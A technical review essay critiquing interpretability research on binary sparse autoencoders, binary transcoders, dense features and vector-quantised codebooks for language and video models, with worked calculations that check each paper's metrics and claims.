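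A score above zero is also easy to get by chance, because one "yes" in eight is enough. If a description fits a random token 5% of the time, a meaningless feature has a 34% chance of passing. Heap et al. (2026) warn in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that even high scores of this kind don't guarantee that a method has recovered what the network learned.

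A large set of features is also not necessarily diverse. A larger norm of the covariance matrix, which summarises how much a set of vectors varies, is not evidence of more diversity, because the norm increases if all the vectors get longer. For a given total variance, the norm is also highest when the vectors differ along only one direction. For example, variances of 4 and 0 along two axes give a norm of 4, while variances of 2 and 2 give 2.8. Counting near-duplicates among the decoder's vectors would be more informative.

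Cho and colleagues also test the features with steering vectors, which are vectors added to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. They extract the vectors from prompts with solved examples, insert them into prompts without examples, and compare the effect with that of vectors from sparse autoencoders. This test is valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone's description of a feature. If the model performs the task better, the vector contains information the model can use. But the individual features could still be meaningless, because arbitrary pieces of the vector could add up to the same effect.

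### Storing hidden states as bits

The bits can also be used to compress hidden states. The method of Cho and colleagues rounds the average of each bit to 0 or 1 to get a default codeword, then stores only the positions where an input's codeword differs from it. In the four-bit example, the default codeword is 0111. The codeword 1101 differs from it in positions 1 and 3, so the method stores only those two numbers. Flipping these bits in the default codeword recovers 1101 exactly, and the decoder then reconstructs the hidden state. Any error in the result therefore comes from the autoencoder, not from the compression of the codeword.

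On hidden states from four layers of Llama 3.2-1B, this reduced 16,713 MB to between 141 and 270 MB, or 0.8–1.6% of the original size. The paper's label for these figures suggests that they include the autoencoder, whose two matrices take about 130 MB as 32-bit numbers. If so, the codes are only a small part of the 141 MB at layer 5, and the ratio would improve with more data.

The reconstructions are rough. Their cosine similarity with the original vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, was between 0.68 and 0.86. The squared error is at least 54% of the original vector's squared length at a similarity of 0.68, and at least 26% at 0.86. Lowering both penalty weights to 10⁻⁹ improved the similarity in every layer. At layer 5, for example, it rose from 0.68 to 0.75, while storage increased from 141 to 170 MB.

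Cho and colleagues attribute the low cosine similarity to errors in the vectors' length. That can't be right, because cosine similarity ignores length. The errors are in the angles, which matter most to interpretability methods in most cases. It would also help to know the cosine similarity when the average hidden state is used alone as the reconstruction. Hidden states in language models tend to share a large common component, so even one fixed vector may have a fairly high cosine similarity with all of them.

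### Decoding from several bits

A single bit cannot represent a feature's intensity, so a property that varies continuously, such as colour, has to be spread over several features. Cho and colleagues suggest this may be why their model finds more features in deeper layers, while the counts for the baselines change less. To preserve more of the intensity information, they propose combining several bits into one real number before decoding, so that the decoder can add different amounts of a vector.

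For example, two bits worth 1 and 2 can represent amounts of 0, 1, 2 or 3 times a basic unit. Each extra bit doubles the number of levels. If the levels are evenly spaced over a fixed range, it also cuts the squared rounding error to about a quarter. The decoder then works like that of an ordinary sparse autoencoder with rounded activations.

However, using several bits per number makes each bit harder to interpret. Going from 1 to 2 changes the bits from 01 to 10, so two nearly equal amounts can differ in every position, and Hamming distance no longer measures similarity. A bit that is on doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is strong, since 01 is weaker than 10. The code also covers fewer features for its size. At four bits per number, 8,192 bits control only 2,048 vectors, the same as the number of entries in the hidden state of Llama 3.2-1B.

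## Are sparse features easier to interpret when they can only be on or off?

In the small language model that Quirke and colleagues studied most closely, on/off features were easier to interpret in an average that counted every feature equally, but not in one that gave more weight to features that fired more often.

Binary features are meant to solve a problem with weak activations. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives each active feature a strength, and a feature can have a clear meaning when it is strong but none when it is weak. One example is a feature from SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters. In the top 70% of its activation range, the feature seems to fire inside the documentation strings of Python code. In the lower part of the range, it also fires on various text that isn't code, so a label that mentions code comments describes only the strong activations.

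Common tests can miss this. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes sparse autoencoders for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, warns that its interpretability scores are based on the strongest activations. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, checks each label on 14 passages. Ten are random, two contain the strongest activations, and two are sampled in a way that favours strong activations.

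Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) argue in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that even when a feature fires exactly when a concept is present, one must also explain why it fires as strongly as it does, or claim that the strength doesn't matter. A binary feature doesn't need this extra explanation because it has the same strength whenever it is on.

### Setting every active feature to one

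A binary sparse coder computes a pre-activation for each feature, selects the k largest (TopK), and sets those features to 1 and all others to 0. The decoder adds up the vectors for the k selected features. To train through this rounding step, Quirke and colleagues use a sigmoid surrogate gradient, with a temperature that controls its steepness.

A short calculation shows why this should prevent weak, unrelated activations. Let r be the part of an activation vector that the other features have not reconstructed, and let v be the vector of one more feature. An ordinary feature can add any positive amount of v, so it can reduce the error whenever r · v is positive. A binary feature has to add all of v, which changes the squared error by

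‖r − v‖² − ‖r‖² = ‖v‖² − 2 r · v

Switching on a binary feature v lowers the squared error only if the residual r extends more than half of v's length in the direction of v. Suppose v has length 8 and r extends 0.5 in that direction. An ordinary feature can add one sixteenth of v and lower the squared error by 0.25, but the binary feature can only add all of v, which would raise the squared error by 56.

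Training therefore doesn't reward turning a binary feature on when only a faint trace of its vector is present. Those traces are still in the activations, so either they add to the reconstruction error or other features have to represent them.

A variant called GroupMax splits the features into k groups and switches on the one with the largest pre-activation in each group. This also gives exactly k active features, and it suits Gumbel-Softmax, which is designed for choosing one option out of several. However, two features in the same group can never be on together, and one feature in each group has to be on for every token, even if none fits.

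Many of the experiments use skip-transcoders, which Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed after finding that transcoder features were significantly more interpretable than those of sparse autoencoders. A skip-transcoder adds a linear function of the component's input x to the transcoder's prediction:

ŷ = Dz + Sx + b

where z is the code and S is a learned matrix. The term Sx covers whatever part of the component's behaviour is close to linear, and the features only have to account for the rest. In the binary version, z consists of bits but Sx still varies continuously, so the model as a whole keeps some information about magnitude.

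Binary autoencoders trained with Adam, a very common optimiser, collapsed almost completely. Adam can work, since Cho and colleagues used it for their entropy-trained binary autoencoder. Still, if a binary coder does worse than a continuous one, part of the reason may be that the binary coder is harder to train.

### Interpretability scores

Quirke and colleagues trained their coders for SmolLM2-135M on a sample of the model's training data, with k set to 16, 32, 64 or 128. The model's cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose more when they put reconstructions from binary coders back into it than when they used those from continuous coders.

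A feature's score measures how well a language model can use a written description of the feature to recognise where it fires. The paper uses two versions of this test, detection and fuzzing. For the 135M model, binary features scored higher on average than continuous ones, but continuous features scored slightly higher when features were weighted by how often they fired.

The difference comes from dense features. The binary skip-transcoder's most frequent feature in layer 9 fired on more than half of 10 million tokens, whereas no feature of the continuous one fired on more than 10%. The very frequent binary features tended to have low scores, and the one the paper examines in detail has no apparent meaning.

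A few such features can change the weighted average. Suppose a coder has 32,000 features and k is 32, so the average feature fires on 0.1% of tokens. A feature that fires on half of them then has as much weight as 500 average features. If 18 features fire this often and score 0.5, while all the others score 0.85, the weighted average is 0.75. The unweighted average still rounds to 0.85.

Activation is also spread unevenly across features in continuous coders. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that in the median sparse autoencoder it examined, 3.3% of features account for half of the total activation strength. The weighted average describes a randomly chosen firing rather than a randomly chosen feature, so it is more useful for explaining what a network does with a given text.

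The appendix contains a test on a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, which gives a different picture. These are the average scores over four layers for skip-transcoders with k = 32:

| Score | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

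In the larger model, the binary features score higher on both detection and fuzzing, with or without frequency weighting. Weighting shrinks their lead in detection from 0.169 to 0.032 but increases it in fuzzing from 0.101 to 0.143. This evidence is weak because it comes from only one training run of each kind. The continuous model's detection score is also identical with and without weighting, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Even so, the paper's main negative result, that frequency weighting cancels the benefit of binarisation, holds only for the smaller model.

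High scores can also overstate how interpretable a feature is. One binary feature with perfect scores on both tests fired on words like "search", "looking" and "quest", but it did not fire on other occurrences of these words in the same passages. The tests did not detect this because they compare passages where the feature fires with random ones, which rarely mention searching.

### What a few features can predict

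Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to predict a labelled property of a text. The table gives the results for skip-transcoders on SmolLM2-135M, averaged over three seeds. "Fine-tuned" means the coder was trained for another round.

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Binary, Gumbel | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
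| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

The paper's table doesn't support its claim that binary coders did worse than continuous ones before fine-tuning and better afterwards. The binary coder was already ahead in layers 9, 18 and 27 before fine-tuning, and it was behind in layer 0 both before and after. Fine-tuning changed its scores by less than one point in every layer.

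The Gumbel version did at least as well as the continuous coder in all four layers without any fine-tuning, although its 0.1 lead in layer 0 is much smaller than the variation between seeds. The plain binary coder's deficit in layer 0 therefore seems to come from how it was trained rather than from using bits, so it is worth checking whether the Gumbel version also has fewer dense features.

The probing results are compatible with the weighted interpretability scores. A probe can use just the few features that suit its task and leave out the dense ones, but an explanation of everything the network does has to include them.

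### Removing features by score

Quirke and colleagues tested whether the features nobody can interpret affect the language model's performance much. They ranked the features of a binary transcoder in layer 9 by fuzzing score and divided them into groups with about the same total number of firings. They then switched off one group at a time and measured the model's loss on 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

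Almost all groups had nearly the same effect on the loss. Only two groups, both with very high scores, increased it more. So interpretable features matter more at the top of the scale, but over most of the range a feature's score doesn't predict its importance.

Switching a feature off exaggerates the importance of dense features, though. If a bit is on for 60% of tokens, its vector v contributes 0.6v to the average output, and removing it shifts the inputs to later computations away from their normal values. A fairer test replaces the bit with its average p. The expected squared change is p‖v‖² if the bit becomes 0 and p(1 − p)‖v‖² if it becomes p. For the bit that is on 60% of the time, these are 0.6‖v‖² and 0.24‖v‖², while for a rare bit they are almost equal. Gao and colleagues use averages this way when they delete parts of a network. With the same method here, the groups that contain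 dense features might turn out to matter less.

### Is polysemanticity ineliminable?

Quirke and colleagues suggest that the binary coder moves the information that weak activations would normally carry into dense features. If so, removing polysemanticity in one place makes it reappear in another, and it may be impossible to eliminate. They suspect this but can't prove it. In that case, they argue, trying to decompose activations fully into interpretable features would be misguided, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus would have been right that the mind isn't built from logical atoms.

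Information that a continuous coder carries in weak activations plausibly moves into dense features when the features are binary. The squared-error calculation shows that binary features with long vectors can't represent small leftovers along those vectors, so training favors other features that can. If the leftovers along some direction follow a bell curve, a single bit does best when it is on for half of the inputs, and it removes 64% of their variance. That would produce the kind of dense feature the paper found. This explanation would be easy to check, because it predicts that dense features have short vectors and that the weak activations of a continuous coder trained on the same data can be used to predict when they fire.

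But even if information does move, it need not be polysemantic, because some quantities inside a network vary in strength for good reasons. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers with mostly zero weights, which makes them easier to understand, and studied how one closes nested lists in Python. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and the strength of the result represents how deeply the list is nested. A later attention head compares it with a threshold. From this, the team predicted that a longer list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. A bit for "inside a nested list" would have hidden this weakness. If a coder spreads such a quantity over several bits, each bit may look meaningless even though the quantity is easy to understand.

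Dense features also occur in ordinary sparse autoencoders and can have real functions there. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied the features that fired on more than 10% of tokens in layer 25 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions these features cover from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder had far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of equally many sparser features had no comparable effect, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense features. Some dense features track the position in a sentence or text, and others promote next words that begin with a certain letter.

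The same paper describes dense features whose meaning seems to change from text to text. These come in pairs with opposite vectors, and each member of a pair stands for one of the current text's topics. When the researchers strengthened one member, a language model usually identified the effect if it was given examples from the same text to compare with the output. For the 11 best pairs, it rated the effect unclear in only 2–5% of cases, compared with 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. Such a feature may have a consistent role, but it would score poorly on a test that uses one description for all texts.

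Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features they found and suspect some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Their results also don't explain why, in layer 9 of SmolLM2, the continuous skip-transcoder had no feature with a density above 10% while the binary one did. Both received the same activations, so the additional dense features must come from binarisation or from how the binary coder was trained.

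### Other explanations for the dense features

A fixed k is one possible cause of the dense features. With k = 32, the coder has to switch on 32 features for every token, including tokens that need only ten. A continuous feature can fill a spare place with a strength close to zero, but an active binary feature always adds its whole vector. Features that do little harm on most tokens are therefore useful as fillers, and they fire often. GroupMax makes this worse. If the meaningful features of a group together fire on 40% of tokens, the rest of the group has to fire on the other 60%. One could test this explanation by letting the number of active features vary across tokens, with an average of k, and checking whether the dense features disappear.

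The optimiser might also be responsible for dense features. With a surrogate gradient, a feature that fires on most tokens early in training may get stuck far above the threshold. Retraining from different starting weights would help to test this. If the same dense features return every time, they probably represent something in the network. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the two densest features were always the same in continuous TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small. One was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger later in the text, and the other was active on about 35% and was stronger earlier. But the paper also reports pairs of dense features with nearly opposite vectors, where the less frequent feature always seemed uninterpretable. It conjectures that these pairs result from failed optimisation, with one feature cancelling unwanted activations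 of the other.

Model size could also matter, since binary features stayed ahead under frequency weighting in the 1.7B model. Several more training runs on that model, with a count of its dense features, would show whether the problem shrinks in larger models. Quirke and colleagues mention two other limits of their study, the use of a single data set and the many dead features in some of their coders. If most features are dead, the rest must fire more often to make up the k active features per token.

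Sun and colleagues' experiment could be adapted to test whether dense binary features reflect the network's own dense directions or are side effects of binarisation. One would remove the directions of these features from the vectors that the coder reconstructs, then train a new binary coder. If dense features reappear in other directions, binarisation creates them; if not, the first set represented something specific. Quirke and colleagues suggest combining binary and continuous features in one model. If a few continuous features replaced the dense bits and had clear meanings, such as position in the text, that would be strong evidence against the idea that polysemanticity just moves from some features to others.

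### Penalising frequent features

A more direct remedy is to discourage features from firing too often. Smith and others, cited by Quirke and colleagues, tried this for continuous autoencoders and did not find it particularly promising. Frequent firing also isn't always a bad sign, since *From What to How* (2025) found that features that fired more often in CLIP, a model that relates images to text, tended to be more interpretable.

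Cho and colleagues report that their binary autoencoder has no dense features. This result doesn't show that an entropy penalty prevents dense features, because selecting features by burstiness can hide dense bits.

*ISBC* (2026) penalizes each bit whose average firing rate differs from a target. In a 16-bit code for news articles with a target of 37.5%, every bit had a rate between 33.7% and 39.6%. The penalty can therefore control how often bits fire, but these bits are dense by design. In a code with thousands of features, the same penalty would push a bit for nouns and a bit for poodles towards the same frequency. Penalizing only rates above some limit, such as 10%, would make more sense there.

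*Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) proposes measures of how faithfully a binary sparse code preserves its input and uses them to compare several families of models under matched conditions. Neither paper repeats Quirke and colleagues' experiment, and no one seems to have replicated it on larger language models yet.

### Binarising after training

One can also train an ordinary sparse autoencoder and binarise its features afterwards. This leaves the features' vectors unchanged. It loses the information in the weak activations, but that information can't move into other features because there is no further training.

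Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, binarised features from Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. They added up each feature's strength over all the tokens of a text and wrote 1 if the sum was greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. A simple classifier using these bits detected toxic texts, harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's safety rules better than classifiers based on word counts or on the last token's hidden state. Keeping only the strongest 20 or 50 features per token, without binarising them, was sometimes slightly better but took more computation.

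This shows that the bits contain enough information for the tasks, but not that they are easier to interpret. The threshold applies to the sum across tokens, so it doesn't reliably remove weak activations. A feature with a strength of 0.1 on each of 20 tokens gets a 1, while a feature with a single activation of 0.9 gets a 0. Gemma Scope's features have a learned minimum strength, which limits the effect, but a feature's sum still has more chances to pass the threshold in a long text than in a short one.

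*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also recommends on/off indicators by default for statistical tests on collections of texts, because activation strength isn't well understood. It acknowledges that strengths are useful for writing descriptions of features. Binarising after training lets researchers use strengths for the descriptions and ignore them in the analysis, whereas a coder trained with bits doesn't produce strengths at all.

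Gao and colleagues tested more directly whether a network needs the magnitudes. They took the circuits that perform a given task in their weight-sparse transformers and replaced every value with one of two levels, chosen to preserve performance. This often worked, though the results were noisy. It tended to work better in larger models with the same number of nonzero weights. Allowing more nonzero weights also helped but made the circuits larger, so the models with the simplest circuits weren't the easiest to binarise. Some parts were understandable but didn't seem to fit into two levels, including one with separate values for "outside a list", "in a list" and "in a nested list".

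Research on language-model features still lacks a comparison between a coder trained with bits and a continuous coder binarised token by token after training, with the same average number of active bits. If both get equal interpretability scores under frequency weighting, the benefit comes from dropping weak activations, and training with bits is unnecessary.

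## What changes when a code selects vectors from a learned codebook?

Vector quantisation compares an activation vector directly with the vectors in a learned list, called the codebook, and selects the nearest. A binary sparse coder, the most similar method, instead uses an encoder to choose features and a separate decoder to store their vectors. Because vector quantisation always selects the nearest entry, every input gets a code, even if that entry fits badly. What an entry represents also depends on which other entries could be selected instead.

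### Choosing and training the entries

The simplest version replaces each vector with a single codebook entry. For the toy layer, a codebook could have two entries, (2, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2). The squared distance from horse, (2.2, 1.4, 0.0), is 0.4 to the first entry and 9.0 to the second, so horse gets entry 1. Cow also gets entry 1, while tractor and tram get entry 2.

K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, improves the codebook by moving each entry to the average of the vectors that selected it. Entry 1 becomes (2.0, 2.0, 0.1) and entry 2 becomes (0.1, 1.2, 2.0). The algorithm then assigns the vectors again and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

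Quantisers that train on small batches usually move their entries more gradually. For each entry eⱼ, they keep a running count nⱼ and a running sum mⱼ:

nⱼ ← λnⱼ + (1 − λ) × (number of vectors in the batch that selected entry j)

mⱼ ← λmⱼ + (1 − λ) × (sum of those vectors)

eⱼ = mⱼ / nⱼ

With λ = 0.99, a common value, old batches fade slowly and the entry drifts towards the average of its recent vectors.

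The formula also shows why unused entries stay unused. If no vector selects entry j, the count and the sum both shrink by the factor λ, so their ratio stays the same and the entry doesn't move. The usual remedy is to move the dead entry onto a vector that the codebook represents badly.

Many quantisers also put an encoder before the codebook and a decoder after it. Selecting the nearest entry blocks gradients just as a threshold does, so training copies the gradient from the selected entry back to the encoder's output. The training objective also includes a commitment loss, which penalises the distance between the encoder's output and the selected entry.

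### How much can such a code express?

A binary code that selects from a codebook of C entries has C bits, one for each entry. If the code selects a single entry, that entry's bit is 1 and the rest are 0. In the example, horse and cow have the codeword 10, and tractor and tram have 01. Any two different codewords of this kind differ in exactly two positions, so the Hamming distance doesn't indicate how similar the two entries are.

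A code that selects k entries has k ones, and two codewords that share s entries are at distance 2(k − s). Its capacity, the largest number of bits of information it can carry, is

log₂ (C choose k)

where "C choose k" is the number of ways to pick k of C entries. If C is much larger than k, this is roughly k log₂ C − log₂ k!. For C = 10,000 and k = 8, that is 106.3 − 15.3 = 91 bits.

| Code | Capacity in bits |
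|---|---|
| 1 of 400 entries | 8.6 |
| 1 of 10,000 entries | 13.3 |
| 1 from each of 8 groups of 1,250 entries | 82 |
| 8 of 10,000 entries | 91 |
| 100 of 10,000 entries | 804 |

Selecting eight vectors instead of one from the same codebook multiplies the capacity by almost seven. Splitting the codebook into groups reduces the capacity by only about 9 bits. These capacities are upper limits because many combinations may never occur.

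### Codebooks inside the network

Tamkin and colleagues did the founding work on codebooks for interpreting language models. They insert a codebook after each attention head, each MLP, or both, just before the result enters the residual stream. The codebook selects the k entries with the highest cosine similarity to the activation vector and outputs their unweighted sum.

Picking the k most similar entries doesn't always give the best sum. Suppose k is 2, the activation vector is (2, 1), and the codebook contains (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0.2). The first two entries add up to the activation exactly, but the first and third are closest to it in direction, so the codebook outputs (4, 0.2). Training has to adjust the entries and the network around them so that this rarely does harm.

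Cosine similarity also ignores length, so selecting entries by it does not stop them from growing. The method therefore adds a loss that pulls the selected entries towards the activation. This loss updates only the codebook, while the network's own weights still train on next-word prediction.

The first test used a finite-state machine with 100 numbered states, each of which could lead to ten others with equal probability. A small transformer read the state numbers one digit at a time and learned to predict the next digit. Its hidden states had 128 entries, too few to give each machine state and each combination of a state with a following digit its own neuron.

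| Codebooks | Entries per codebook | k | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 96.8% |
| Attention only | 2,000 | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention and MLP | 10,000 | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention and MLP | 20,000 | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention and MLP | 20,000 | 128 | 95.8% |

In the last three MLP layers of the model in the third row, Tamkin and colleagues found codes that fire on the second digit of a particular state, such as the 0 in 40. As detectors of their states, these codes had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same recall. When the team replaced the codes in the MLP layers with those of another state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to what would follow that other state. Replacing the codes in a single MLP layer had much less effect.

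This is strong evidence because the true states are known and the intervention had the predicted result. But the model with the clearest codes is the worst at the task, producing valid transitions less than two thirds of the time. With k = 128, the network does nearly as well as the original, and each activation is a sum of 128 vectors in a 128-dimensional space.

In later layers, codes also stop matching states one to one. States that lead to similar predictions often share a code, presumably because the network is already preparing its output. Most codebook entries were inactive. In the first MLP codebook, only 11 of the 10,000 entries were active, about as many as there are digits. But starting with fewer entries made the model less accurate.

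### Language models and control

The largest model in the paper has 24 layers and 410 million parameters. After further training on Wikipedia articles, its prediction loss was 2.41 without codebooks and 2.74 with a codebook on every attention head and k = 8. A model with 160 million parameters reached 2.72 after the same kind of training, so adding the codebooks raised the loss about as much as switching to a model less than half the size.

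Codebooks on the MLP layers did worse, with a loss of 3.03 at k = 100. Splitting each MLP output into 16 pieces, and selecting 64 codes for each piece from its own codebook, lowered the loss to 2.57. But that version is hardly a tight bottleneck. If each codebook has 10,000 entries, the paper's default, its capacity is about 8,900 bits per layer, more than the 4,096 bits needed to store the original vector at 4 bits per number. The attention version has 16 heads per layer, so its capacity is about 1,460 bits per layer, compared with 91 for a single codebook.

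Some codes fired on months after a preposition, others on names beginning with B or on units of area. To test whether codes affect the model's output, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that fired on more than half of the tokens in some text, kept those that seemed to represent a topic, and switched them on while the model generated text.

| Topic | Unsteered | One code replaced per codebook | All codes replaced |
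|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The percentages give the share of texts that mention the topic. The codes clearly influence what the model writes about. But the measure is a crude search for words such as "player" or "league" for football, and only "game" for video games, so a high percentage is little evidence that the text makes sense.

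All these results come from an altered network. When the team froze the model's weights and trained only the codebooks, next-word accuracy on Wikipedia fell from 46% to 31%, and the share of valid transitions on the state machine fell from 96% to 58%. The network therefore has to change to work well with the codes, and the codes' meanings may not apply to the original network. This limitation is acceptable for deploying the new network but not for auditing an existing one.

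### Sorting the states of a frozen model

Later methods leave the model's weights unchanged and fit a quantiser to recorded activations. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applies one to the last layer of four language models that classify film reviews, online comments or news articles. An encoder adjusts each hidden state slightly, the quantiser replaces the result with the nearest of 400 codebook entries, and a decoder rebuilds the original hidden state.

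The method picks the initial codebook entries from the data, starting with the vector farthest from the average and repeatedly adding the vector farthest from all those already chosen. During training, it moves any entry unused for 100 steps to one of the worst-represented vectors in the batch. After training, each entry stands for a concept, which consists of the tokens assigned to it and the average of their encoded vectors. In a model that sorts news, for example, one concept contains the names of baseball players and another contains words for insurgents, militias and detainees.

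The main argument for the method is that it scales better than the older approach, hierarchical clustering. Hierarchical clustering repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, so it requires the distance between every pair of vectors, and 200,000 vectors form 20 billion pairs. Yu and colleagues compared the methods on hidden states with 2,048 entries.

| Method | Smaller run | Largest completed run |
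|---|---|---|
| Vector quantisation | 10,000 vectors: 1 minute, 1.9 GB | 500,000 vectors: 9 minutes, 2.5 GB |
| K-means | 10,000 vectors: 1 minute, 1.8 GB | 500,000 vectors: 7 minutes, 17.5 GB |
| Hierarchical clustering | 100,000 vectors: 3.5 hours | 200,000 vectors: 229 GB |

The figures for hierarchical clustering are for ordinary memory and the others are for GPU memory, but the gap in memory use is too large for that to matter. The quantiser's advantage over K-means is less fundamental, because it comes from reading the data in small batches. K-means also has a batch version, which the paper doesn't test.

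To check whether the concepts matter to the model's decision, Yu and colleagues remove a concept's vector v from the hidden state h that the model uses for its answer:

h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

This subtracts the part of h that lies along v. The more the model's confidence changes, the more the concept is supposed to matter. The quantiser caused the largest change in 7 of 12 combinations of model and data set. On Llama-2-7B, the quantiser's change for toxic comments was 0.123, compared with 0.080 for hierarchical clustering and 0.050 for K-means. On RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, the three methods were almost equal for news, at 0.726, 0.722 and 0.718.

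The paper also compares the concepts with features from public sparse autoencoders, using a newer Qwen model. Removing a concept had a larger effect than removing the average hidden state of tokens that have the same strongest feature, though that average isn't what a sparse autoencoder would normally remove. Setting the five strongest features to zero instead changed confidence for toxic comments by 0.327, slightly more than the quantiser's 0.304. For film reviews, it changed confidence by only 0.062, compared with the quantiser's 0.296.

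### From a lower layer to a higher one

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier quantiser, built by many of the same researchers, that works like a transcoder. The quantiser uses activations from one layer, usually layer 8 of 12 in the smaller models, to predict those of layer 12. Adjacent layers share much of their content because each adds its result to the residual stream. The researchers hope that a code for the step between layers will not represent the same feature twice.

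The encoder mixes the original vector x with a transformed version:

z = (1 − α)x + α · LN(Wx + b)

LN is a normalisation step and α is a learned number between 0 and 0.5. The 0.5 limit keeps z close to the original. When α could rise to 1, the quantiser used far fewer codebook entries. During training, the quantiser picks at random among the five nearest entries, with closer entries more likely. The decoder is a six-layer transformer.

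This decoder receives the selected entries and, through attention, the encoder's unquantised output. Much of the information used for reconstruction can therefore bypass the codebook, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence of a good code. When Garg and colleagues removed the bypass, the entries became more alike in eight of nine settings, and deleting entries usually had less effect. They argue that the bypass handles low-level detail, leaving the codebook free to represent distinct concepts.

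Some of the 400 entries are more useful than others. Perplexity, which is 2 raised to the entropy of the choice, measures how many entries are effectively in use. It was 139 for a codebook of 400 entries and only 185 for one of 1,200.

For each text, the team finds the word that contributed most to the model's prediction, looks up its entry and removes the entry's direction from the vector for the whole text. A small classifier, trained on the unaltered vectors, then predicts the label. The method caused the largest drop in the classifier's accuracy in 5 of 12 settings, more than any competitor did. It beat its single-layer version in 9 settings, but by less than half a percentage point in 3 of them.

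The paper's headline result is a 93% relative drop in accuracy, from 88% to 6%, for RoBERTa on film reviews. Removing information about sentiment should not push accuracy that low, because the reviews are either positive or negative and a classifier without that information would still be right about half of the time. An accuracy of 6% means that the altered vectors still encode the sentiment, but with the opposite sign.

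The projection itself can cause this. Suppose all text vectors have a large part in common and a small part that depends on sentiment, such as (10, 1) for positive reviews and (10, −1) for negative ones. A strongly positive word has the entry (10, 2). Removing that entry's direction from the positive review's vector, (10, 1), leaves (0.19, −0.96), which is negative. Removing the direction of a negative word's entry, (10, −2), from the same vector leaves (0.58, 2.88), which is still positive.

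The real entries do have much in common, with an average cosine similarity for RoBERTa of 0.75 on film reviews and 0.91 on news. The example also fits a control experiment in which Garg and colleagues removed other active entries instead, preferably distant ones, and accuracy on the film reviews fell only to 62%. So the selected entry does carry information about the review's sentiment, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how much the model depends on it. Subtracting the average vector before the projection would make this test, and those by Yu and colleagues, more informative.

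The human study avoids this problem. Fourteen people looked at word clouds made from the selected entries for 19 film reviews and guessed the model's prediction without seeing the text. They were right 78% of the time with the quantiser and 54% with hierarchical clustering, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Four language models also rated the concepts from 1 to 3, and the quantiser's average was slightly higher than the single-layer version's (1.89 compared with 1.82).

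The selected entry depends on both the word and its context. In a negative review, "entertainment" selected an entry with 91% of its tokens from negative reviews, and in a positive review it selected one with 97% from positive reviews. A reader can therefore infer the prediction from the word clouds. But these entries may represent the verdict on the film more than the idea of entertainment, especially since RoBERTa had been fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative.

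### Eight symbols for video

*Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) applies the same idea to V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting the vectors of hidden parts of a video. The model never produces pixels, so nobody can look at its output to see what it has learned. The probe leaves the model frozen and assigns each of its vectors to one of eight codebook entries. A 16-frame clip yields 1,568 vectors, each describing a patch of 16 by 16 pixels over two frames.

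The vectors are long and nearly equal in length, which, according to Liu, would make the codebook collapse onto a few entries. The probe therefore projects them to 256 dimensions and scales them to length one, so that only their direction matters. An earlier version, which averaged all patches at each time step, used only 5% of its codebook entries and showed no significant difference between archery and bowling. Without the averaging, the probe used five of the eight entries.

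Using 48 clips of five actions, Liu compares pairs that differ in grip (archery and bowling), object shape (kite flying and high jumping), and rhythm (marching and archery). In each pair, the two actions had different distributions of symbols. The mutual information, which measures how much one symbol helps identify which of the two actions it came from, was between 0.036 and 0.117 bits. It was highest for rhythm, as one would expect from a model trained to predict over time.

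These amounts are small. Liu divides them by 3 bits, the capacity of a choice among eight entries, and gets 1.2–3.9%. A better comparison is with the 1 bit needed to tell two equally common actions apart, which gives 4–12%. The paper also reports a Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, of up to 0.342. For two groups of equal size, this divergence equals the mutual information. Since 0.342 squared is 0.117, the reported figure appears to be the square root of the mutual information and not separate evidence.

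The p-values, all below 0.0001, also warrant caution because the chi-squared test assumes independent observations, and patches from the same clip are far from independent. With about ten clips per action, a single unusual background could produce a significant difference.

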